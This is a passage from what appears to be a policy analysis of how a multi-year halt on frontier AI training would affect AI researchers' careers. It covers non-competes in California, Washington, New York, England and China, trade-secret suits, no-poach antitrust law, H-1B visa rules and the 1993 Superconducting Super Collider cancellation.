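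A laboratory that cheated would offer the same work but would have to recruit quietly. Every experienced researcher it approached could report it, and a sudden effort to hire pretraining specialists would look suspicious to inspectors. It would probably rely on its existing staff, at least at first. The exempt laboratory is therefore more likely to hire away idled researchers, although non-competes and trade-secret claims might slow some moves.

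### Work outside frontier training

**Product and inference work.** The easiest change would be to work on existing models, either at the same company or at one of its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI already recruit heavily from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Stripe and Databricks, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, so many of their staff used to work in the ordinary software industry. Hiring at large technology companies is 25% below its 2019 level, according to SignalFire's 2026 report, but the share of engineers who specialise in AI has risen 39% since ChatGPT appeared. Infrastructure engineers would probably find work quickly.

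If a halt pushed whole research teams into product work, some researchers would probably leave because they had less scope for research. Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune that the lab's shift from open-ended science towards its Gemini products had made it less appealing. In November 2026 John Langford, who led Microsoft's AI Frontiers research group, resigned after a restructuring moved the group into the company's product-focused AI division. He said the change left little scope for the research his team had set out to do, according to Mint's *Who is John Langford?*.

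**Robotics and science.** DeepMind has been gaining staff in robotics and in machine learning for science while losing specialists in language models. It competes with Nvidia, the chip maker, for some of these people. Both fields use many of the same methods as frontier training, and the narrower kinds of halt would not restrict most of their experiments. Many researchers might move into these fields during a long halt.

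Investors have recently been willing to put very large sums into start-ups founded by researchers with strong records. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London and raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says that unusually many researchers are founding companies and taking friends with them.

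It is unclear how many researchers leave to start companies. The 40% of DeepMind leavers who did not join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI must include all the founders, but also everyone who went to a university or a smaller company. Infobae reports that many of the people who left OpenAI started companies or joined competitors. A halt would rule out new companies that planned to train frontier models, but others could build products on existing models.

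Founders can leave as well. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to quit Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, within a year. She said the role was affecting her health, and days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI.

A university post would let a researcher publish, which has become harder at some companies. In 2025 DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. But universities pay much less and have far fewer chips, so they would suit people who wanted to work on theory or small experiments. The three-year halt would also cover university research, so moving there would do little to avoid it.

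**Government and defence.** Any government that enforced a halt would need inspectors who could recognise a disguised training run, and idled researchers would be the best qualified. Inspection work would also keep some of their knowledge in use. Military jobs might be harder to fill. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026, according to Curi.

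**Finance.** Trading firms and banks could use researchers' statistical and programming skills, and can pay more than universities or governments can. They hired physicists after the United States cancelled a particle accelerator in 1993.

**Leaving work.** Thousands of Anthropic employees probably have enough money to stop working for good. The Information's Palazzolo raised the question on the day of the listing, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Wealth seems a weaker reason to stop than one might expect. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients with large shareholdings still ask what would happen if their circumstances changed. That worry might keep people in work, but it could also make them sell shares and look for a safer employer when a halt began.

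Researchers who no longer need the money would decide based on how much they value the work. Many of them stay because they want to build the next model, so a sabbatical would look much more attractive if nobody were allowed to build it.

### Researchers who want a slowdown

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition on "pacing the frontier", according to Curi. If such employees supported a halt, more of them might stay than would for pay alone. If the researcher in the worked example valued safety work during the halt at 0.4 million dollars a year instead of nothing, staying through a three-year halt would be worth 1.2 million dollars more, making it slightly better than leaving.

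The petition is weak evidence of how many would do this. Signing it was much easier than giving up three years of frontier work, and some signers may not be researchers. Supporting a slower pace is also very different from supporting a total stop for years.

Resignations over safety can support either view. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and accused both companies of "playing with our lives". Infobae reports that he called for more coordination between laboratories and raised the possibility of temporarily stopping work on the most powerful models. Mediafax reports that David Robinson resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards and criticised its attitude to risk.

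Coxon did the kind of work that a halt would forbid. He left while training was continuing, and a halt would have addressed much of his complaint. Resignations like his are therefore no reason to expect more departures during a halt, and a credible halt might have kept him. Several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns and remained at Anthropic. But someone who has concluded that the work is dangerous may never want to return to it, with or without a pause. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Coxon has since pledged to donate his shares, so money probably would not have kept him.

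Other researchers want to go faster. Weng's reported new job at OpenAI is on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to improve later AI systems. An executive recruiter told Axios that researchers move partly for money and partly out of "some ego about changing the world". People with those motives would lose the most from a halt and have the strongest reason to join an exempt laboratory.

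Researchers who opposed a halt would therefore be more likely than its supporters to leave for wherever training continued. An exempt country could end up with a small group who were unusually determined to build the most capable models and unusually sceptical of the reasons for stopping.

### The physicists of the Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the US government was building near Waxahachie, Texas. Congress cancelled it in October 1993 after the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million. The project employed about 2,100 scientists, engineers, technicians and other staff. Between Thanksgiving and Christmas, the laboratory sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 of them, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994).

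The rest of the field could absorb only a few of them. Fermilab, a large accelerator laboratory near Chicago, expected 120 of its own people to retire or leave over the following months, but its director planned to hire only 18 of the Super Collider's 150 high-energy physicists, who study fundamental particles.

The article *No PhDs Need Apply* reports that 28% of the physicists who lost their jobs were still unemployed. Of those who had found work, 55% were in high-energy physics, and others had joined pension funds, banks and brokerages. So about 40% of all those who lost their jobs stayed in their field, and 32% worked outside it.

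Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) cites an October 1994 estimate in *Science* that about half had found work outside physics. This roughly agrees with the first set of figures if "half" means half of those with jobs. Otherwise, the loss was larger than those figures suggest.

Jim Dunlea, who had worked on one of the detectors, was at the investment company Fidelity by February 1994, four months after the cancellation. He said he had struggled to get people to understand his skills. George Yost, a former leader of the same detector project, helped manage the laboratory's library until April 1995 and then taught himself a programming language, hoping to find contract work. Fred Gilman, a senior manager, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The last of the laboratory's 190 physicists with doctorates left in June 1995, about 20 months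 after the vote.

A committee led by Robert White, president of the National Academy of Engineering, had tried to prevent this. It advised Texas to keep perhaps as few as 100 well-chosen scientists and engineers who would know how to use the magnets and computers if a new purpose emerged. This would have cost at most $20 million to $30 million a year, or 3% to 5% of the $640 million that Congress had set aside to close the project. The committee warned that the chance to keep them would last only a few months. Sixteen months after Physics Today reported that warning, the site had no physicists left.

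AI researchers would be in a much better position than the Super Collider physicists. Their skills are in demand across the software industry, and many of them are rich. Their employers would still have products to sell, whereas the Super Collider laboratory had nothing else to do. Most importantly, Congress ended the project for good, so its physicists could not wait for work to resume. I expect a smaller share of AI researchers to leave their field during a halt of a year or less. The outcome in Texas looks more relevant to a three-year halt that governments kept extending.

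The cancellation also resembles a halt in one country more than a mutual halt, because Europe was planning its own large collider at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Riordan argues in *A bridge too far* that the American decision helped put Europe in the lead. Even before then, as many as 20% of the physicists working at CERN were American. Physicists could join CERN's experiments while keeping a university post at home. Frontier AI companies guard their methods and don't usually let outsiders join their work like this, so an American researcher who wanted to keep training frontier models would normally have to join a foreign company outright.

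When the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled, what happened to each physicist depended a great deal on their employer. The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* reported that most of the Harvard professors who had worked on the collider could turn to other projects, while two of the university's engineers lost their jobs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future* reported that two dozen Russian physicists who had moved to Waxahachie faced particular difficulty because science in Russia was short of money. Most frontier AI researchers work for companies and have no university post to fall back on.

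## Non-competes, garden leave and trade-secret claims

A researcher who wants to join a rival laboratory during a halt may have signed a contract that forbids it. A non-compete bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set time. Garden leave also delays the move, but the employer keeps paying the researcher in the meantime. Whether an employer can use either one depends mostly on where the researcher works, and California and China have very different rules.

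### The United States

In California, section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exception covers people who sell a business, so a founder who sells a start-up to a laboratory can still agree not to compete with the buyer.

Two further laws took effect in January 2024. One voids a non-compete wherever and whenever the employee signed it, and lets employees sue an employer who tries to enforce it. The other makes it unlawful to include one in an employment contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so a large share of American frontier researchers can resign and start at a rival the next day.

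Washington state, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, still allows non-competes for employees who earn more than $126,858.83 a year, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). Frontier researchers earn far more than that, so the threshold doesn't protect them. Courts presume that a clause longer than 18 months is too long, according to the law firm Fennemore. A laboratory that laid off idled researchers could enforce the clause only if it paid their base salary for as long as the restriction lasted.

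Washington's ban on non-competes takes effect on 30 June 2027. It also voids clauses that employees have already signed, except where legal proceedings began before that date, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Washington State Bans Almost All Noncompetes* (2026). For example, if a researcher leaves Microsoft on 1 January 2027 with an 18-month non-compete, the restriction will end after six months unless Microsoft goes to court before that date.

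Washington's new law also covers agreements that make someone forfeit pay or benefits for taking a lawful job, according to Parsons Behle's *Washington State Noncompete Ban to Take Effect June 30, 2027*. The law probably rules out clauses that take back vested shares from anyone who joins a competitor, but it probably doesn't affect ordinary vesting, which doesn't depend on the person's next job.

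New York has no general ban on non-competes. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed one in December 2023, and Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) doesn't list New York among the states with bans. New York courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer's legitimate interests require and doesn't cause the employee undue hardship or harm the public. Some have refused to enforce one against an employee dismissed without cause. A New York laboratory would therefore have a better claim against a researcher who resigned during a halt than against one it had laid off.

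The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to replace these state rules with a national ban. It finalised the ban in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas blocked it before it took effect (Michigan Public, *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes*, 2025). The commission voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals (Morgan Lewis, *FTC Rule Abandoned*, 2025) and formally removed the rule in February 2026 (Orrick, 2026).

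The FTC now challenges individual employers instead. Ferguson and Holyoak, two of the commissioners who voted to give up the rule, argued that staff should have spent their time on such cases rather than on the rule, and noted that the previous commission had brought only four in four years. Case-by-case enforcement would probably be too slow to help a researcher with a twelve-month non-compete.

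### Britain

British law matters here mainly because Google DeepMind is based in London. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of its UK staff had to wait up to a year before joining a competitor. According to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*, people working on projects such as the Gemini models often had six-month restrictions, and senior researchers could have year-long ones. Some spent the time on garden leave with full pay. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

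An English court will enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and geographical area, as Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains. The law firm adds that many employees may obey clauses that a court would reject. A DeepMind researcher thinking of challenging the clause would have to weigh the cost of a lawsuit against a year at full pay, and many would probably wait out the year.

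In May 2023 the British government proposed capping non-competes at three months, but Parliament had not legislated by the July 2024 election, according to Blake Morgan's *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review*. The next government published a working paper in November 2025. Its options include a cap of one, three, six or twelve months, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Working Paper Options To Reform Noncompete Clauses In Employment Contracts*. The competition regulator, the CMA, backed reform in its response. The consultation closed in February 2026, and no decision seems to have followed.

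### China

Articles 23 and 24 of China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, allow non-competes for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. A frontier researcher would almost always count as senior technical staff. Non-competes can last at most two years after the job ends, and the employer must pay compensation every month, as the Shanghai government's *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025) sets out.

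Disputes over how widely employers could apply these clauses led to an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, which took effect on 1 September 2025, according to CMS's *SPC’s Opinion (II) Series 1*. Employees who had no contact with their employer's secrets can now have the clause declared ineffective, and a court can narrow a clause that is too broad for what the employee knew.

Three days later the labour ministry (人力资源社会保障部) published guidance for companies, *企业实施竞业限制合规指引* (2025). It recommends monthly compensation of at least 30% of the employee's average pay over the previous year, or 50% if the restriction lasts more than a year. Penalties for breaking the non-compete should generally not exceed five times the total compensation. Employees can ignore the clause if the company falls more than three months behind on payments. The guidance is not legally binding, as HSF Kramer's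 *PRC compliance guidelines for non-compete restraints* notes, but it is a useful indication of what a company might have to pay.

For a one-year restriction at 30%, total compensation is 3.6 months' pay and the suggested maximum penalty is 18 months' pay. For two years at 50%, compensation is twelve months' pay and the maximum penalty is five years' pay. If a rival tripled a researcher's salary, the first year's raise would equal two years of the old salary, enough to cover the penalty for the one-year restriction but far short of the penalty for the two-year one. Paying the penalty might not free the researcher, though, because the guidance also lets the old employer demand that the person keep to the agreement afterward.

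The AI dispute closest to frontier training involves Zhou Chang, who led the large-model team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly hired him in 2024 at several times his old pay, along with more than ten colleagues (TechNode, *ByteDance recruits Alibaba's large model leader amid dispute*, 2024). The dispute didn't stop ByteDance from recruiting most of a team at once.

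Outside AI, Chinese courts have ruled both for and against employers. *竞业限制协议并非“签了就算”* (刁, 2026) describes a case in which a materials company demanded more than 4 million yuan from a maintenance engineer who had left and later taken a marketing job at an aluminium producer. The court rejected every claim because the company had not shown that he knew any secrets.

A Beijing court was much harder on a teacher who left an education company and quickly joined a rival to teach the same four courses from very similar materials (张, 2026, *入职与“老东家”关联公司有竞争关系的企业，劳动者被判赔50万*). It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan in damages, return his compensation and obey the rest of the two-year restriction, relying on evidence that he had access to unpublished course plans and business secrets. A pretraining researcher would resemble the teacher much more than the engineer.

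Some Chinese employers enforce non-compete clauses aggressively. *我疆画地为牢*, by the commentator 兽楼处 (2026), describes former employees of the drone maker DJI who faced claims after joining companies on its list of competitors. One faced a claim for 2.5 million yuan. Another found that the evidence against him included footage from a camera hidden in a fire-equipment box outside his home. The account comes largely from the former employees, so it may leave out DJI's side. DJI's list has at times included Huawei, Xiaomi and several carmakers. If an AI company drew up a list that broad, an idled researcher in China would struggle to find even ordinary product work.

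| Place | Can an employer enforce a non-compete on a frontier researcher? | Pay during the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, except after the sale of a business | Not applicable |
| Washington state | Yes, usually up to 18 months, until the ban of 30 June 2027 | Required after a layoff |
| New York | Yes, if reasonable | No general requirement |
| England | Yes, if reasonable | Depends on the contract |
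| China | Yes, up to two years | Required; 30% to 50% of salary recommended |

### How a halt changes the cost of waiting

Normally, a researcher under a non-compete loses more than pay, because the field advances while they wait. A former DeepMind employee quoted by TechSpot said that a year is "forever in AI". During a halt, the researcher would not fall nearly as far behind, because their former colleagues would not be doing frontier training either.

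Let $T$ be the length of the halt in months and $N$ the length of the non-compete. If a researcher leaves $d$ months after the halt begins, the non-compete ends at month $d+N$. The frontier work it costs them, in months, is

$$L = \max(0,\; d + N - T).$$

The table gives $L$ for someone who leaves on the first day of the halt, and the latest date they could leave without missing any frontier work.

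| Length of non-compete | Three-month halt | One-year halt | Three-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Loses 3 months | Loses nothing if they leave by month 6 | Loses nothing if they leave by month 30 |
| Twelve months | Loses 9 months | Loses nothing if they leave on the first day | Loses nothing if they leave by month 24 |
| Two years | Loses 21 months | Loses 12 months | Loses nothing if they leave by month 12 |

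If a researcher with a twelve-month non-compete leaves at the start of a one-year halt, the restriction ends when training resumes. A rival then gets an experienced researcher when it can use one for frontier training. If the researcher was on garden leave, the old employer has also paid them for the year.

In a three-month halt, the same clause still works fairly well as a deterrent. In a three-year halt, if the researcher left at the start, even the longest clause Chinese law allows would expire a year before training resumed. The employer couldn't prevent this by delaying the start of the restriction, because the two-year limit runs from the end of the job.

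The restriction also protects the employer less during a halt. Normally, a rival that waits a year to hire someone gets knowledge that is a year out of date. If nobody has trained a larger model during that year, most of what the researcher knows about the last big run is still current. This would be most true in the three-year case, in which algorithm research stops too, although the researcher's skills might have faded by then.

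A Chinese company could use this argument to justify a longer clause, since the labour ministry recommends setting the length partly by how long the secrets stay valuable. But two years at 50% costs more than three times as much as one year at 30%, and a company with no new models to sell might not want to pay that. Under the ministry's guidance, the company could release the researcher early, typically by paying an extra three months' compensation.

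Researchers would still lose money by waiting out a non-compete. In China, a researcher paid 30% of salary for a year would lose the other 70%, unless they found other work that the clause allowed. A rival could cover the loss with a signing bonus, which would be small compared with what leading laboratories have paid for researchers.

The larger risk is that the halt might end early. Someone who leaves at the start of a planned one-year halt would miss nine months of frontier training if governments lifted it after three months. That risk would keep some people from resigning.

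Evidence from outside AI suggests that non-competes reduce job changes only modestly. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it changed its competition law. Job changes among inventors then fell by 8.1%, and by 15.4% among the most productive, according to 虎嗅's *大疆前员工创业潮* (2026). A similar effect at OpenAI, where about 18% of employees seem to have left each year, would lower that rate to between 15% and 17%. Inventors in 1980s Michigan are a poor match for AI researchers, who receive much larger offers and whose employers have more to gain from suing. But the larger effect on top inventors suggests that non-competes most reduce departures among the people a laboratory most wants to keep.

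### Trade-secret claims

A California laboratory can still protect information as a trade secret if the information is valuable because others don't know it and the laboratory takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. For a frontier laboratory, this could include training code, data recipes and the results of failed experiments.

The main US federal trade-secret statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, lets a court order someone not to use or disclose a secret, but not stop them from taking a job merely because of what they know. California courts also reject the theory of "inevitable disclosure", the argument that a former employee couldn't do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. A laboratory would therefore need evidence of actual or threatened misuse, such as copied files.

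xAI's case against OpenAI shows how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of recruiting its staff to obtain its secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that the company had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

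xAI's second attempt centred on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted his knowledge of reinforcement learning. In June Judge Lin dismissed the case for good, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or knew that he might have done so, and that employers routinely ask candidates about past work.

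Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, says a company suing over trade secrets has to show that its competitor received and used them. In her view, suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough on their own.

The individual researcher is more exposed to legal risk than the new employer. xAI also sued Li himself, and that case was still active when Judge Lin dismissed the one against OpenAI. Li denies wrongdoing. A researcher who is sued might have to pay lawyers for years, and other laboratories might hesitate to hire them. The threat of a suit could therefore discourage some moves even if the former employer would lose in court.

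Apple's suit against OpenAI is about consumer devices rather than model training, but it shows how far these disputes can escalate. Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of using Apple's secrets to build hardware. OpenAI filed counterclaims in November, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*. OpenAI accuses Apple of gaining its secrets by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI, and of intimidating staff who want to leave. Each company denies the other's claims. About 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI, so the dispute has not stopped recruitment.

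China also penalises individuals. In May 2026 the market regulator in Hangzhou fined an algorithm expert named Sun 350,000 yuan, according to the National Law Review's *China’s SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected*. While still employed, he set up a company in his spouse's name and sent it his employer's prompts, review rules and data-labelling instructions, which the company used to build a similar model. National regulators call it China's first trade-secret case about a specialised AI model. National rules in force since June 2026 also protect failed experiments, but let people use their general skills and industry experience in a new job.

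The distinction between general experience and trade secrets would matter a great deal in a halt. A researcher who remembers that a certain way of scaling up training tends to fail is using knowledge that falls between the two. Without copied files, a former employer would find it very hard to prove that the researcher had used a trade secret.

A halt would also delay evidence of misuse, possibly for years, because a rival couldn't use stolen methods in a frontier run until training resumed. The American statute gives a company three years to sue from when it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it. If a laboratory learned in the first weeks of a three-year halt that a departing researcher had taken files, it would have to sue by about the time training resumed, before it could know whether the rival had used them in a new model.

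### Agreements not to hire from each other

Laboratories that feared losing staff might want to agree not to recruit from one another until training resumed. Such an agreement would very probably be illegal in the United States, where several of these companies have already faced legal action over similar ones.

In 2010 the Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call each other's employees, meaning not to approach those who hadn't applied for a job. The companies settled by promising to stop. Lucasfilm settled a similar case later that year.

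Employees then brought a class action for about 64,000 people who had worked at the seven companies between 2005 and 2009. The employees' expert estimated the lost pay at around $3 billion. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. The other four offered $324.5 million, but Judge Lucy Koh rejected that in 2014 as too low compared with the first settlement. She approved their $415 million settlement in 2015. Together, the settlements came to about $6,800 per employee before lawyers' fees.

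Agreements between competitors not to hire each other's staff are generally illegal, even if they have good effects. The exception is an agreement that supports a real joint project and is reasonably necessary for it. Two laboratories that lent each other safety researchers could probably promise not to recruit those people during the project, but they couldn't extend the promise to everyone who trains models.

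Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and AI researchers' losses could be large. If an agreement denied 2,000 researchers a $500,000 raise each for one year, they would lose $1 billion in total, and the laboratories could owe $3 billion. Losses might be smaller under a mutual halt, since laboratories would have less reason to bid for each other's staff. They would be largest near the end of the halt, when every laboratory was trying to rebuild its teams.

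A laboratory can lawfully decide on its own not to recruit from rivals, but its chief executive would have to be careful about announcing the decision, because regulators might read the announcement as an invitation for others to do the same.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement between companies to slow development as a limit on output, which is also usually illegal in itself. A lawsuit filed in September already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) and Google of making such an agreement, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

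Lawyers disagree about how strong that argument is. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and are lawful, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories have hurt themselves by talking about slowing down instead of developing shared safety protocols. An agreement not to hire would be harder to defend than a joint slowdown or shared protocols, because it would directly reduce workers' pay and wouldn't make any model safer.

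If governments imposed the halt by law, the laboratories wouldn't need an agreement to stop training. But that law would not automatically let them make agreements about hiring, which would need their own legal protection.

A statute would give the strongest protection. In 2004, after doctors brought an antitrust suit against the system that matches medical graduates to hospital training posts, Congress passed a law that made the system lawful but did not allow hospitals to fix pay. Congress could write a similar exemption for AI laboratories during a halt, but would probably also have to override state laws, including California's.

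Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a narrower route. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement approved by the government. The attorney general must first find that no less anti-competitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. That would be hard to show for a hiring agreement, because a laboratory could pay its researchers to stay instead.

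Regulators could also issue guidance or review a proposed agreement in advance, but this would protect the companies much less, because it would mainly commit the agencies themselves. Private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out. The risk of private suits would matter because private employees won most of the money in the Silicon Valley case.

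Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad one to allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern, but suggested that existing law was sufficient.

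Even with an exemption, a hiring agreement would bind only the companies that signed it, so a researcher who couldn't move to another American laboratory would have more reason to consider one abroad.

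## US visa rules and emigration to third countries

If a laboratory laid off researchers during a halt, the Americans could take months to look for work, but their foreign colleagues might have to find a new sponsor within weeks or leave the country. Many of the foreign researchers hold an H-1B, the main US temporary work visa for skilled employees, which ties them to one sponsoring employer and generally lasts up to six years. Nobody seems to have published a count of frontier researchers who hold one.

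### An H-1B researcher kept on without work

Suppose a pretraining researcher at a California laboratory holds an H-1B when a one-year halt begins. To sponsor the visa, the laboratory had to promise the Department of Labor that it would pay at least the required wage, which is the higher of what it pays similar staff and the going rate for the job in that area.

If the laboratory keeps the researcher on with no work to do, it must keep paying the full wage. Under 20 CFR 655.731(c)(7), available on eCFR, employers owe that wage when a worker is idle because of the employer's decision, a lack of assigned work, a missing permit, or any other reason outside a short list of exceptions. The exceptions are absences the worker requests, absences caused by illness or injury, and genuine dismissal.

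The regulation doesn't mention a government ban on the work. But a laboratory barred from training models looks much like one that lacks a permit, and the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62I* (2016) lists a missing permit among the cases where an employer still owes wages. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Benching H1B & E3s (Unproductive Time)* applies the same rule to an employer shutdown. Lost revenue doesn't excuse an employer from paying either. The National Law Review describes a case in which a Labor Department judge held an employer to the promised wage despite its claims of hardship.

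A laboratory could therefore put American researchers on unpaid leave during a halt, but not H-1B researchers unless they asked for leave for their own reasons. Keeping the researcher in the earlier worked example idle on a $500,000 salary would cost the laboratory $1.5 million over a three-year halt. A company with thousands of employee millionaires could afford that, but a start-up would find it harder. The rule protects salary but not the value of shares, so it covers much less than a frontier researcher's total pay.

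Time on the payroll during a halt would also count towards the H-1B's six-year limit. A three-year halt would use up half of it, so a researcher who had already spent four years on an H-1B would reach the limit before training resumed. Time outside the United States doesn't count.

### Sixty days after a layoff

If the laboratory dismisses the researcher, its duty to pay wages ends. It must notify the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the visa system, and usually has to offer to pay for the researcher's journey home.

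The researcher then keeps lawful status for up to 60 consecutive days, or until the authorised period ends if that comes first, under section 214.1(l)(2) of Title 8, reproduced in NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.1*. The researcher may not work during this grace period, which is available once in each authorised period. DHS can shorten or refuse it.

To stay in the same kind of job, the researcher needs a new employer to file a petition before the 60 days run out. A rule known as portability lets an H-1B worker start the new job as soon as that employer files, without waiting for approval. The Insightful Immigration Blog, written by immigration lawyers, describes starting a company and continuing the H-1B through it, which could suit researchers who were already thinking of founding a start-up. Others could apply to change to another status, such as student or visitor, though Temple University warns that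 some of these don't permit work.

Even in the three-month halt, a researcher laid off on the first day would have to find another job or leave the country within 60 days, about a month before training resumed. Laboratories could cheaply extend this time by keeping researchers on the payroll, because DHS usually counts the 60 days from the last day for which the worker is paid. Two extra months on a salary of $500,000 would cost about $83,000 and double the time available.

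Enough employers look able to sponsor new workers to absorb a modest number of layoffs. DHS estimates that about 3,795 workers a year, almost all on H-1Bs, obtain a new employer's petition during the 60-day grace period after losing a job, according to MundoNow's *New Visa Proposal Could Force Workers to Leave the US* (2026). That averages about 620 every 60 days. If half of the 3,000 to 7,000 people a halt might idle worked in the United States, a quarter of those held H-1Bs, and laboratories dismissed half of that group, about 190 to 440 people would need a new sponsor at once. These shares are guesses. DHS's figure also counts only workers who found a sponsor, so it doesn't show how many failed.

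A non-compete could make it much harder for a researcher to find a new employer in states that enforce such clauses, because it can last a year and the visa allows only two months for the search. Even where the old employer must pay the researcher while the non-compete lasts, as in Washington state for now, payments after a dismissal would not normally preserve the visa. The researcher would have to find a sponsor that didn't compete with the old laboratory, or go abroad. California's refusal to enforce non-competes therefore matters more to foreign researchers than to Americans.

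### The proposal to end the 60 days

On 11 September 2026 DHS proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period for foreign workers who lose their jobs. Workers with no other right to stay would lose their status the day after their job ended, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating The 60-Day Grace Period For Foreign Workers*. They could then face removal from the country (de Guzman, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*). The proposal would keep a separate ten-day period at the end of a completed visa, but this wouldn't help someone dismissed early.

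Public comments closed on 10 November. No final rule had appeared by 25 November, so the 60 days still applied, according to EB1A Experts (2026), a visa consultancy.

DHS proposes to end the grace period that some foreign workers get after their job ends. It argues that a work visa should last only as long as the work, and that the change would save staff time, because staff had to consider whether the grace period applied in more than 1.9 million filings between October 2017 and May 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce disputes the saving. Shen (2026) points out in the Chamber's submission to DHS, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, that the department doesn't know how many of those filings needed more than a first look. The Chamber represents employers and has an interest in easy hiring, but its point about the missing data is fair.

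Without the 60-day grace period, a dismissed researcher who wanted to stay would have to apply at once for another status, such as visitor, and any new employer's petition would have to wait for a decision on that application. Otherwise the researcher would have to leave, and could start a new job only after petition approval, a visa appointment and travel. Nairametrics' *US moves to end 60-day grace period for foreign workers* (2026) notes that officials can sometimes excuse a gap in status, but a researcher couldn't count on that.

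Under current rules, most foreign researchers who were laid off in a halt and had good job offers could stay in the United States. Under the proposal, they could stay only if they found a sponsor before their last day, so dismissing foreign staff would come close to sending them abroad.

### O-1 holders, recent graduates and the green-card queue

Some senior researchers hold an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. They get the same 60 days after a layoff and would lose them under the same proposal. The H-1B wage rule doesn't cover them while they are idle, and they would change jobs more slowly than H-1B holders because they can't start until DHS approves the new employer's petition. But the O-1 has no annual quota or six-year limit.

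Recent foreign graduates often work on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work in their field for 12 months after a degree. Science and engineering graduates can add 24 months. OPT has its own unemployment limit of 90 days in total, rising to 150 with the extension. Someone who began OPT at the start of a three-year halt would have used up all 36 months by the time training resumed, and would then need to win a place in the H-1B lottery.

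US law limits the share of green cards, which give permanent residence, that can go to people born in any one country. The limit is about 7% of the total each year, and demand from China far exceeds it. In October 2025 the State Department was issuing green cards to China-born workers in the main category for advanced degrees who had joined the queue in spring 2021. The wait for the top category, which covers people of extraordinary ability and outstanding professors, was nearly three years. Because the limit is based on country of birth, a researcher born in Shanghai who has studied in California since the age of 18 still waits in the Chinese queue.

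| Status | Kept on without work | Laid off | Three-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
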